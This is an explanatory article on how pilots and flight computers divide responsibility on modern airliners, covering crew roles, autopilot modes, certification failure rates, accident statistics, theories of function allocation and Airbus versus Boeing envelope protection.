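# How pilots and flight computers share responsibility for an aircraft

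## What do the pilots do on a modern airliner, and what do the computers do?

Two pilots and a set of flight computers fly a modern airliner together. Flight computers steer the aircraft, limit what the pilots' controls can do, manage the route or warn the crew. The computers, their sensors and their software make up the aircraft's automation. On an ordinary flight, the pilots decide where the aircraft should go and the computers do most of the steering. Each can also catch some of the other's mistakes. For example, a pilot can switch off an autopilot that turns the wrong way, and a warning computer can sound an alarm when the crew descends toward a hill.

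This division of work developed over most of a century. Airliners of the 1930s had autopilots that did little more than keep the wings level and hold a heading. The first automatic touchdown with paying passengers came in 1965, on the British Trident. In 1988 the Airbus A320 brought airlines digital fly-by-wire, in which computers receive the pilot's inputs and move the control surfaces (the hinged panels on the wings and tail that make the aircraft roll, pitch and turn). Throughout these changes, pilots kept formal charge of the flight path. Under *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one pilot is always controlling the aircraft, whether the autopilot is on or off.

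One pilot is the pilot flying, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the flight path, talks to air traffic control and assists. The captain commands the flight, but the captain and first officer commonly take turns as pilot flying. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), a circular on cockpit procedures, describes how this monitoring should work. If the aircraft drifts above the approach path, the pilot monitoring calls out the deviation, and the pilot flying answers and corrects it. After two calls with no response, the pilot monitoring can announce that they are taking control and climb away for another approach. The rule exists partly because silence may be the first sign of incapacitation, a pilot's full or partial loss of the ability to fly.

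### One flight, from planning to parking

Our example is a twin-engined jet on a flight of an hour and a half, the length that Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) uses for its phase-by-phase figures.

Before the flight, a dispatcher at the airline uses planning software to pick a route, an altitude and a fuel load, and the captain accepts the plan or asks for changes. One pilot then loads the route into the flight management system, the computer that calculates speeds and altitudes for flying it and sends steering targets to the autopilot. The crew also enters the aircraft's weight and uses it to calculate the takeoff speeds, usually on a tablet.

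The other pilot cross-checks the entries against the paperwork. According to *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, no system tests whether the typed and computed figures are consistent, and pilots tend to trust a number once the computer accepts it. If someone types a weight ten tonnes too low, the computed takeoff speeds will be too slow for the aircraft's actual weight. The FAA wants crews to run reasonableness checks, which are quick comparisons with what they already know about the flight, because automated systems are "correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong".

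Checklists guard against a simpler kind of error, forgetting a step. *Safety behaviours* (2019), published by Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, describes how two test pilots took off in Boeing's prototype Model 299 bomber in October 1935 without releasing the lock that holds the control surfaces still on the ground. Both died in the crash. Boeing responded with written lists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing, so that pilots didn't have to fly a four-engined aircraft from memory. But an interruption can make a crew lose its place in a checklist. Interruptions are most likely before takeoff, when ground staff keep appearing and time is short. The FAA recommends that a crew unsure of its place restart that part of the list from the top.

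Taxiing is almost entirely human work. A controller chooses the route, one pilot steers and brakes, and the other follows the airport chart and looks out for traffic.

On the runway, the pilot flying advances the thrust levers, and the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust, sets the power the crew has calculated. The pilot monitoring watches the engines and calls out the speeds. The crew can still stop on the runway up to one of those speeds, and at most airlines only the captain can decide to stop. The pilot flying then raises the nose, by hand on nearly all airliners. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick or control column sends a command to the computers, which work out how far each control surface must move to carry it out. The computers also apply envelope protection, which stops or discourages the pilot from exceeding limits of speed, pitch, bank, load or angle of attack.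 How firmly it does so depends on the manufacturer. Many airliners lack most of these features, including the Boeing 737, which still connects the pilots' controls to its main control surfaces through cables and hydraulics.

The pilot flying usually engages the autopilot soon after takeoff and initial climb, which together last about two minutes. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to meet a target such as a heading or an altitude. The FAA notes that on average pilots fly by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually just takeoff and landing. A pilot who keeps flying by hand can follow the flight director, a pair of bars or a similar symbol on the main display that shows the pitch and bank needed to meet the same target. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016) covers autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust together.

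The autopilot's mode is the rule it is following at that moment to reach or hold a target. In one kind of climb mode, the engines stay at climb power and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the chosen speed, so the rate of climb depends on how much thrust the engines can produce. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb and the autothrottle controls the speed. At low altitude the two modes can look alike. At high altitude the engines have little thrust to spare, and an autopilot in vertical speed mode can hold its rate of climb while the aircraft slows toward a stall. The FAA uses this risk to explain why pilots must know how each mode relates thrust to speed.

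The crew reads the current modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main display that the circular describes as showing "who is doing what". Some modes are active, while others are armed to take over when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the altitude the crew has set. A wrong selection may therefore do nothing visible for several minutes. Many training programmes teach a four-step habit for managing modes, which SKYbrary lists as confirm, activate, monitor, intervene.

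Cruise takes up 57% of the flight, about 51 minutes. The flight management system supplies the route, the autopilot steers along it and the autothrottle holds the speed. The pilots compare fuel with the plan, talk to controllers, choose a way around storms and monitor the aircraft. Warning systems also monitor it, each for a narrower range of problems. A crew-alerting display lists faults in the engines, electrics and hydraulics and often brings up the matching checklist, but according to SKYbrary, a complex failure can overwhelm the crew with messages. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. The collision avoidance system exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, issues an instruction to climb or descend. In most aircraft, the pilot flying then carries out the instruction by hand.

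Cruise takes up more than half of flying time but accounts for only 10% of fatal accidents. Problems can still arise at a handover, when control passes from the automation to a pilot or back. In one event on Boeing's list for 2025, the autopilot of a United Airlines 787 disconnected in cruise, the aircraft strayed from its altitude and one person was seriously injured.

The flight management system calculates where to begin the descent, but controllers often change the plan by assigning headings, speeds and altitudes to fit the aircraft into a queue. The pilot flying sets these on a panel or has the pilot monitoring do it. A late change of runway is harder to handle because one pilot must re-enter the arrival as the aircraft descends. SKYbrary advises switching to basic modes, such as a selected heading, until there is time to reprogram. Airlines can unintentionally make the checking harder.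 The FAA describes one airline's rule, since dropped, that required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, which distracted a pilot just when new altitudes and radio frequencies were likely to arrive.

Final approach and landing take under four minutes. On most flights, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot during final approach and lands by hand, while the pilot monitoring calls out any drift in speed or path.

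Pilots use automatic landing mainly in fog. The autopilot follows two radio beams from the runway, one for left-right alignment and one for the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. At around 50 feet, the autopilot begins to raise the nose to soften the touchdown and the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle. On suitably equipped aircraft, the system then steers along the runway centreline. Two or more autopilot channels normally run together so that one fault near the ground does not leave the aircraft without guidance. The pilots decide whether the runway, the wind and the aircraft's equipment allow an automatic landing, check that each stage happens, and break off the approach if one does not. After landing, they taxi to the gate and shut down the engines by hand.

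Boeing reports that 48% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 happened during final approach and landing, which make up 4% of flying time. Ten of the 36 jet accidents it lists for 2025 were tail strikes on landing, in which the rear fuselage hits the runway. Any aircraft is slow and low during landing, with little room to recover, whether a pilot or a computer is flying it. The figures do not separate automatic landings from manual ones, so they cannot show how much hand flying contributes to these accidents.

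### What the computers have to sense

Each of these systems can only be as good as the measurements it works from. One of these measurements is the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses lift.

| System | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | Attitude and acceleration from gyroscopes and accelerometers; height and airspeed from air-pressure sensors |
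| Autothrottle | Airspeed, engine readings and, near the ground, radio height |
| Flight management system | Position from satellites, motion sensors and radio beacons; a navigation database; weights and winds, often typed by the crew |
| Fly-by-wire computers | Position of the pilots' controls, rotation rates, airspeed, angle of attack |
| Stall warning | Angle of attack from small vanes on the fuselage |
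| Terrain warning | Position, radio height, a stored terrain map |
| Collision avoidance | Radio replies from other aircraft, own height |
| Automatic landing | Runway radio beams and radio height, plus the autopilot's own inputs |

Pilots and computers depend on the same few sensors for several tasks. Airliners carry more than one of each important sensor so that computers and pilots can compare them, but ice can block several air-pressure probes at once. The autopilot, the autothrottle and the pilots' own speed displays may then go wrong together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event defeats both the automation and the crew's ability to correct it.

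Satellite navigation is similarly vulnerable, and the problem is getting worse. According to the 2025 safety report from the airlines' trade association (IATA, 2026), reported jamming of satellite signals was 67% above its 2023 level. Reported spoofing, in which a false signal gives the aircraft a wrong position, had risen by 193%.

### From five people to two

An airliner crossing an ocean around 1950 might have had five people on the flight deck: captain, first officer, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator. Radio operators were the first to go, because much of their job was sending and receiving Morse code over long distances, and clear voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position from the sun, the stars and radio bearings. Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which tracks position by adding up the aircraft's accelerations,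 made it possible to update the position continuously without a navigator, and most airlines stopped using navigators during the 1960s and 1970s.

The flight engineer lasted longer, working at a side panel of gauges and switches for fuel, electrics, hydraulics and cabin pressure. By the mid-1970s, according to CASA, the average airliner had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls. The third seat became hard to justify once automatic controllers took over routine jobs such as balancing electrical loads, and electronic screens brought engine and system readings together in front of the pilots. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s. Unions and manufacturers fought over crew size on larger jets until 1981, when a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation. The Boeing 767 entered service with a crew of two in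 1982, and the 747-400 followed in 1989.

As specialist crew members left the cockpit, machines took over some of their work and the two remaining pilots handled the rest, including the radio, data entry and dealing with faults. Each departure also left one fewer person to notice problems. Some manufacturers and regulators have since considered flying with fewer than two pilots.

### How rare a failure has to be

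Before a new airliner type can carry passengers, its maker must convince a regulator that its systems are safe enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their effect and limits how often each class may occur, with lower limits for worse effects.

| Class | Effect | Average frequency per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
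| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew so overloaded that nobody can rely on it to do its tasks accurately or completely, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit dates from the 1960s, when the British authority certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. It therefore set a target for systems of one in ten million. Checking the total over every possible failure was impractical, so the authority assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion. The world's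 commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing, so a failure that occurred at exactly the limit rate would happen about once in thirteen years across all of them.

A second rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore calculate how often combinations of failures would occur. If a hidden fault is present no more than a thousandth of the time, and the second fault needed for disaster occurs once in a million hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. This multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent, so the FAA also asks manufacturers to look for common causes.

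When a manufacturer analyses a failure, it may count on the pilots to deal with it, which can move the failure into a less severe class. To do this, the manufacturer must verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time, without exceptional skill or strength. It may then treat the corrective action as done. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a number on crew error, so an analysis that calculates hardware failures to nine decimal places can depend on a yes-or-no judgement about the crew.

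A fault's safety classification may depend heavily on whether the crew is assumed to respond promptly. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would destroy the aircraft if the crew did nothing. If the assessment assumes a prompt response, the fault might be classed as major. But if one crew in a hundred fails to respond, the fault destroys an aircraft once in ten million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress directed that manufacturers document failure modes, and pilots' response times to them, more clearly. The 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

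### How often the arrangement fails

Airline accidents of all kinds are rare. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

Boeing gives a lower figure for 2025, about 1.09 accidents per million departures (36 in 33.1 million). It counts only larger jets, while IATA includes propeller-driven turboprops, whose accident rate is about four times that of jets. Boeing also leaves out Air India Flight 171, in which 241 people on board died, because the international group that classifies accidents still listed its cause as unknown. Leaving it out removes most of the year's deaths from Boeing's total.

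Both rates describe crews and automation working together. No airline carries passengers on jets without pilots, and none flies modern jets without flight computers, so there is no comparable figure for either alone. The long improvement can't settle the question either, because engines, training, weather forecasting and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Pilots still tend to have a firm view. In *The Case For Keeping Two Pilots*, Felix, writing as a Canadian airline pilot, argues that two trained people working alongside the automation is the safest arrangement. His argument and most of the certification system assume that pilots and computers together are safer than either would be alone, a broader claim that is much harder to prove.

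## On what principle should work be divided between people and machines?

Researchers call the division of tasks between people and machines "function allocation." On airliners, it mostly happened piece by piece as crews shrank from five people to two. Since 1951, psychologists and engineers have proposed several principles for doing it deliberately. They disagree most about how to assign tasks that a computer can do as well as a pilot.

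To compare the principles, suppose a twin-engined jet loses one of its hydraulic systems in cruise. The flaps and brakes will work less well, so the aircraft needs more runway than usual. The crew could reach an airport with a short, wet runway in 15 minutes or one with a long, dry runway in 40. The fluid level in a second hydraulic system reads slightly low, which may or may not mean another leak. Either the crew or a computer has to choose where to land.

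### Give each task to whichever does it better

The oldest of these principles comes from a study of air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared people with the machines of their day on eleven abilities. The comparison became known as the Fitts list, after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts.

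| Ability | Better in 1951 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | No, sensors are now more sensitive |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | People | Often not |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Less and less, though it does for conventional flight computers |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | No for storage, and less and less for recall |
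| Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | People | No, machine learning does this |
| Exercising judgement | People | Less and less, though it does for conventional flight computers |
| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly | Machines | Yes |
| Doing repetitive, routine work | Machines | Yes |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | Yes |
| Reasoning from fixed rules, including calculation | Machines | Yes |
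| Doing many things at once | Machines | Yes |

The machines' advantages have lasted. To illustrate how slowly people react, Fitts and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft.

People have lost most of the advantages the Fitts list credited them with. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list "well out of date". De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, but even they accepted that computers could already beat people at recognising faces, reading lips and answering factual questions in some conditions. General-purpose AI has since taken on much of the improvising and judging too. But the flight computers on airliners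 run fixed programs that engineers wrote and tested in advance, so the crew still has to improvise if a failure falls outside those programs.

The list divides the work sensibly in the hydraulic failure. The computer calculates the fuel needed to reach each airport and the distance needed to stop, and the pilots judge whether the low reading means a second leak. But if new software could interpret the reading more accurately than a captain, it would get that job too under the list, and eventually the whole decision. Critics argued more generally that once engineers can describe a task exactly, they can build a machine to do it, so comparing people with machines leads to designing the people out. Fitts had noticed the problem himself, and in 1962, as de Winter and Dodou recount, he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

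Other advice in the 1951 report has aged better. Fitts and colleagues warned against assuming that people could watch a complex automatic system and take over when it broke down. They considered monitoring one of the worst jobs to give someone who has to stay alert, and later experiments tested this view. They wanted people to do active, interesting work and machines to check it, much as railways let people run the trains but relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. They also predicted that pilots who relied heavily on the autopilot would lose some of their manual flying skill. On this advice, the crew would choose the diversion airport and the computer would warn them if the runway was too short.

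### Separate the flying from the checking

By 1980, microprocessors were cheap and small enough to take over most cockpit tasks. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that designers should ask whether they ought to automate a task, rather than whether they could. They thought cockpits might already have more automation than was good for safety.

One of their examples was a safety device on the Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner. After an engine failure, pilots sometimes shut down the wrong engine. The device was meant to prevent this by sensing the loss of power and turning the failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and people died when the aircraft ditched in the Pacific. The terrain warning system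 had a much better record. Crashes into terrain fell sharply after airliners began carrying it in the 1970s, although pilots complained about its false alarms.

The propeller device acted on the aircraft, while the terrain warning only alerted the crew. Wiener and Curry treated control and monitoring as separate scales, so a designer could automate either one without the other. If computers do little controlling or monitoring, pilots face heavy workloads and fatigue. If computers do most of the controlling, pilots may become bored, lose skill or become complacent, which means they check a reliable automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants. Pilots can also fly by hand while computers check the aircraft's speed, height and distance from terrain.

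Automatic checking also adds to the messages that can overwhelm a crew. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747.

A flight can be pictured as a set of nested control loops. In the innermost loop, an automatic damper stops the aircraft from swaying, which requires corrections too fast for a person to make. The next loops out are steering and then navigation. The outermost loops contain occasional decisions, such as where to divert. That choice depends on current and forecast weather, the runway, the surrounding terrain, landing aids, maintenance, passenger facilities and fuel prices. The best airport by one of these criteria may be the worst by another.

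Wiener and Curry thought a computer might list the options or recommend one, but they predicted that pilots would always make the decision because of its complexity, the cost of the software, legal liability and social pressure. Better and cheaper software weakens the first two reasons. Liability and social pressure could still keep the decision with the captain even if a computer would make a better one.

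### Start from the person in command

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of guidelines for NASA, starts from the captain's responsibility for the flight. US regulations make the captain ultimately responsible for its safety and give the captain almost unlimited authority to carry out that duty. Billings reasoned that pilots can command a flight only if they are involved in it, and can be involved only if they know what is happening. Because automation can fail, pilots must be able to monitor it, which is possible only if it normally behaves predictably. Pilots can fail too, so the automation must also monitor them. Finally, each needs information about the other's intentions to distinguish a mistake from a change of plan.

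A computer that displayed only the name of a diversion airport would not meet these conditions. The captain would need to see which facts the computer had used, especially whether it had allowed for the weaker brakes. The computer could warn the crew that their chosen runway was too short only if it had their plan.

Billings also argued that people deserved their central place because they can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that designers never imagined, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa in 1989. He doubted that computers would ever match this flexibility. That prediction looks much weaker now, but his argument from responsibility doesn't depend on it. The argument from responsibility does take the captain's legal authority as given, so designers can use it to work out how to support a captain who has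 to decide, but it cannot establish that the captain ought to be the one deciding.

### Divide the task into stages

The approaches so far mostly treat choosing an airport as one task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits such tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage.

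A ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer can share the choice itself. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At higher levels, it lists the options, narrows them down, recommends one, acts if a person approves, or acts unless a person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts alone and the person has no say.

| Stage | With little automation | With a lot of automation |
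|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pilots ask by radio for the weather and runway conditions | A computer collects them for every airport within range |
| Analysing it | Pilots look up stopping distances in a table | A computer calculates them, allowing for the failed hydraulics |
| Choosing | The captain considers all the airports | A computer picks one unless the captain objects |
| Carrying it out | A pilot flies there by hand | The autopilot flies there and lands |

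A designer could automate every stage of a task except deciding what to do, and leave that to the pilots. To decide how much to automate each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues would first consider how each arrangement affects the pilots' workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and manual skill. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

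Even when the captain chooses the runway, the choice depends on the computer's analysis. If that analysis leaves out weakened brakes, a runway that is too short will look long enough, and the captain may choose it.

The model describes the options in much more detail than the Fitts list, but choosing among them is still difficult. *To automate or not to automate* (*Ergonomics*, 2023) criticises such classifications as largely descriptive, with little guidance on how or why to allocate a particular task. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental results to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They would rather study complex work as it happens and draw design principles from that. Levels are still a convenient way to describe automation, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has its own set for AI.

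### The work that automation leaves behind

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that when a computer takes over a task, the rest of the pilot's job changes too, because automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA, a nickname for the Fitts list, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) In their view, a list of who does what therefore misses automation's most important effects. They proposed that designers instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

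Wiener and Curry collected incidents that illustrate such a change. Inertial navigation spared crews much of the work of plotting their position, but someone had to type in the starting point. One crew entered a northern latitude at an airport in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the system detected the error until after takeoff, and the crew had to turn back because they could not reset the system in the air. An airline training manager reported that good first officers had become inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline doubled their en route training time. The complacency was one manager's impression, but the airline took it seriously enough to pay for the extra training.

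Automating part of the diversion decision would change the captain's work in a similar way. If a computer ranked the airports, the captain would no longer have to compare every runway, but would have to judge within minutes whether to trust the ranking. After years of good rankings, the captain might also be out of practice at comparing airports without help.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories about cooperation between people and machines are hard to test and that engineers cannot use them to decide whether to automate a given task. This is a serious weakness, because a team designing a diversion aid has to decide whether it will recommend an airport, and they cannot settle that just by aiming for good cooperation between the computer and the crew.

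They also defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that roughly describes which tasks designers do automate. In aviation, robotics and driving, computers have usually taken over routine control while people have kept diagnosis and planning. Even if the description is accurate, it gives designers no reason to think the usual division is the safest.

Part of the dispute is about what Fitts and colleagues were trying to do. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), their field aimed from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report itself cautioned against treating people purely as machines. The report also warned about poor monitoring and lost skill, decades before computers became common in cockpits. Its approach was therefore less crude than the list alone suggests, but a designer who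 used only the list would miss these warnings.

### SAFEdeck: keep the pilot flying

In a later paper, Wiener argued that designers should stop treating people mainly as monitors and bring them back into a more active role. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, proposed a cockpit for NASA that would give pilots such a role.

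Schutte and colleagues start from the view that an aircraft needs a human on the flight deck to deal with emergencies and other situations that nobody anticipated. The rest of their design is meant to keep that person ready, so a pilot may keep a task that a computer could do better if doing it maintains skill and attention. They contrast this with automating everything possible and giving people the remaining tasks, which tend to be difficult and unrelated to one another. They also cite studies in which automation reduced pilots' physical workload but increased their mental workload.

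Pilots can direct a modern airliner with the stick or control column and thrust levers, through the autopilot panel, or through the flight management system. SAFEdeck has only the stick and throttle, both with motors that can vibrate or push back against the pilot's hand.

To hand over control, the pilot flies to a route, lines up with it, selects it from the available options and pulls a trigger on the stick. The automation can then follow an airway, a holding pattern, a climb or an approach. The pilot takes over again at the next major turn or change of altitude. Setting an altitude on the panel only creates a target and does not make the aircraft climb or descend.

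The automation helps with precision. If the pilot begins to level off near the target altitude, the automation makes the final small corrections. The stick can also move as if in a groove, so that pulling straight back makes the aircraft climb without leaving its route. The groove follows the movements that the pilot would need without assistance, so if the assistance fails, the pilot is already making the right ones.

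The pilot and the automation are supposed to back each other up. The pilot takes over if the automation fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. The automation issues a reminder before each planned change, another when the change is due, and increasingly urgent alerts if the pilot does nothing. It then makes a planned turn itself, but the pilot has to do something substantial to silence the warning. Schutte and colleagues added this requirement so that pilots would not rely on the automation to make the turn.

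If the pilot also fails to respond at the next planned change, the automation treats the pilot as possibly incapacitated. It broadcasts an emergency signal, plans a route to the nearest acceptable airport and lands there. It might descend first, in case the pilot lacks oxygen. A pilot who recovers can override it. In this one situation a computer would choose the diversion airport, although Wiener and Curry predicted that pilots always would.

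In the usual arrangement, a crew with failed hydraulics could enter a new destination in the flight management system and watch the autopilot fly there. A SAFEdeck pilot would compare the two airports on a separate planning device, turn the aircraft towards the chosen route, line up, select it and pull the trigger. The pilot would repeat this at each major change along the way. Handling the damaged aircraft several times before landing might reveal a change in how it responded. But it would mean more physical work during an emergency and more chances to forget a turn, so the design relies heavily on reminders.

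Schutte and colleagues compared a simplified version of SAFEdeck with manual flying and with automation like that on modern airliners, using a simulator that reproduced part of a pilot's job. Twenty-four experienced pilots, none qualified to fly on instruments alone, each made four flights of about an hour in fictitious airspace. While flying, they had to change their plans, recognise targets and do calculations. The researchers also made both automated systems fail and measured how long the pilots took to notice.

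The pilots noticed the failure sooner with SAFEdeck than with airliner-style automation. They also reported less mental demand and effort than when flying manually, and they preferred SAFEdeck to both alternatives. Many of the other differences favoured SAFEdeck but were not statistically significant. The researchers reported no significant reduction in workload compared with airliner-style automation.

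The faster detection supports the central idea that an active pilot is readier to step in. Noticing a failure earlier would give a crew more time to choose between the short wet runway and the long dry one, but the study reported no significant improvement in the pilots' decisions. Airline pilots might also respond differently, because they are qualified to fly on instruments, work in pairs and have years of practice with conventional autopilots. Schutte and colleagues listed a full version of the design and further usability studies as the next steps.

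## Who has the last word when the pilot and the computer disagree?

A fly-by-wire computer receives the pilot's command before the control surfaces do, so its software can weaken or block that command. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, the software enforces hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed in normal operation however far they move the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners have soft limits, where the controls become heavier near the limit but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

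### A full pull on an Airbus

Suppose a terrain warning sounds, and the pilot of an Airbus pulls the sidestick all the way back and holds it there. Sensors send the stick's position to the flight control computers. The A320 has seven and the A330 has five, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*. The computers combine the stick position with the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack, calculate how far the elevators on the tail should move, and signal hydraulic actuators to move them.

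In normal flight, the stick commands a load factor rather than an elevator position. Load factor is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight, expressed in g. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g and the aircraft stays on its path. Pulling back raises the load factor in proportion, up to 2.5 g with the flaps retracted.

The nose then rises and the aircraft slows. If the nose reaches 30° above the horizon, the computers stop it there. As speed falls, the wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. Once that angle passes a threshold, the stick begins to command angle of attack instead of load factor. Full back stick now gives the largest angle the software allows, which engineers set below the angle at which the wing stalls. The autopilot disconnects if it is still on, and the autothrottle may apply full thrust regardless of the thrust levers' position. If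 the pilot lets go of the stick, the angle of attack returns to the threshold.

The limit a pilot reaches first depends on speed. A wing's maximum lift rises with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed can reach only about 1.7 g (1.3 squared) before it stalls. At that speed, the angle-of-attack limit takes effect long before the load limit. The load limit comes first only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed.

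The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350 give figures for load, pitch and bank. Angle-of-attack limits vary with the position of the flaps and slats, the movable panels that increase lift at low speed. The figures below are for the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. They come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

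| Quantity | Hard limit in normal operation |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps retracted | 2.5 g upward, 1 g downward |
| Load factor, flaps extended | 2 g upward, 0 g at the low end |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67°, or 45° if the aircraft is also flying too fast |
| Angle of attack, before the crew selected the second flap setting | Protection begins at 8°, maximum 11° |
| Angle of attack, at the second flap setting | Protection begins at 14.5°, maximum 17.5° |

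A pilot has to hold the stick over to keep the bank beyond 33°. On release, the aircraft rolls back to 33° by itself.

The bank limits correspond to the load limits. In a level turn, only the vertical part of the lift supports the aircraft's weight, so the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or 2 g at 60° and about 2.5 g at 66°. The FAA requires the A350's software to let pilots reach at least 60° with flaps extended and 66° with flaps retracted, so a pilot can use almost all of the permitted load in a level turn. The load figures are also minimums that the software must allow in its normal state.

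### When the protections drop out

Airbus uses the term "control law" for the rule that converts stick movements into the aircraft's response. Everything described so far happens in normal law. When computers, sensors or control surfaces fail, the aircraft drops to a simpler law with fewer protections. SKYbrary lists the steps for the A330. The air-data units in its list measure speed and height, and the inertial units measure attitude and acceleration.

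| Law | Examples of what triggers it | Protections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything needed is working | None |
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one elevator or one air-data unit; loss of flap position sensors | Pitch limit, automatic stall protection, automatic full thrust |
| Alternate 2 | Both engines stop; faults in two air-data units or two inertial units | The same, plus the bank limit and sometimes high-speed protection |
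| Direct | All three primary computers or all three inertial units fail | All of them |

In direct law, the elevators follow the stick directly, and the pilot must adjust the horizontal tail by hand to keep the aircraft in balance. If every flight control computer loses power, a mechanical backup lets the crew hold the aircraft roughly level with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while they restart the computers.

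Airbus (2023) states that the normal-law protections remain available after any single system failure. This seems inconsistent with SKYbrary's list, in which one faulty elevator or air-data unit can disable some of them.

In alternate law, the load factor still stops at its limit, but the same full pull can now stall the aircraft. A spoken stall warning replaces the automatic protection, and at low speed the computers also push the nose down. The pilot has to recover in the conventional way, by lowering the nose. A pilot who has learned that a full pull is safe must remember that it no longer is, probably while dealing with the failures that caused the switch to alternate law. The crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled an A330 in alternate law in 2009.

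### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing introduced fly-by-wire to its airliners with the 777. Bartley (2001) explains in *Boeing B-777* that the engineers kept the control column and wheel of earlier models and made them feel much the same. The pilot's movements still go to computers, and actuators behind the controls push back against the pilot's hands.

If the pilot of a 777 rolls past a set bank angle, the wheel becomes much harder to turn, but the pilot can still roll further by pushing harder than the actuator does. To protect against stalling, the computers lower the nose when the aircraft slows below a reference speed, which the pilot sets with switches on the wheel. The pilot cannot set this speed below a minimum, but can still fly slower, and even stall the aircraft, by holding the column back against a heavy force.

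The 777 also has simpler modes for use after failures. A total loss of air data, for example, puts the aircraft in secondary mode, where it loses the autopilot and all envelope protection at once. In direct mode, which the crew can select with a switch on the overhead panel, the pilots' commands bypass the main flight computers. An Airbus crew can get past the limits only by forcing the aircraft out of normal law, which takes longer than pulling harder.

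Boeing and Airbus also handle disagreements between pilots differently. On the Boeing 777, a mechanical link joins the captain's controls to the first officer's, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks move independently, and each has a button that lets its pilot take priority over the other.

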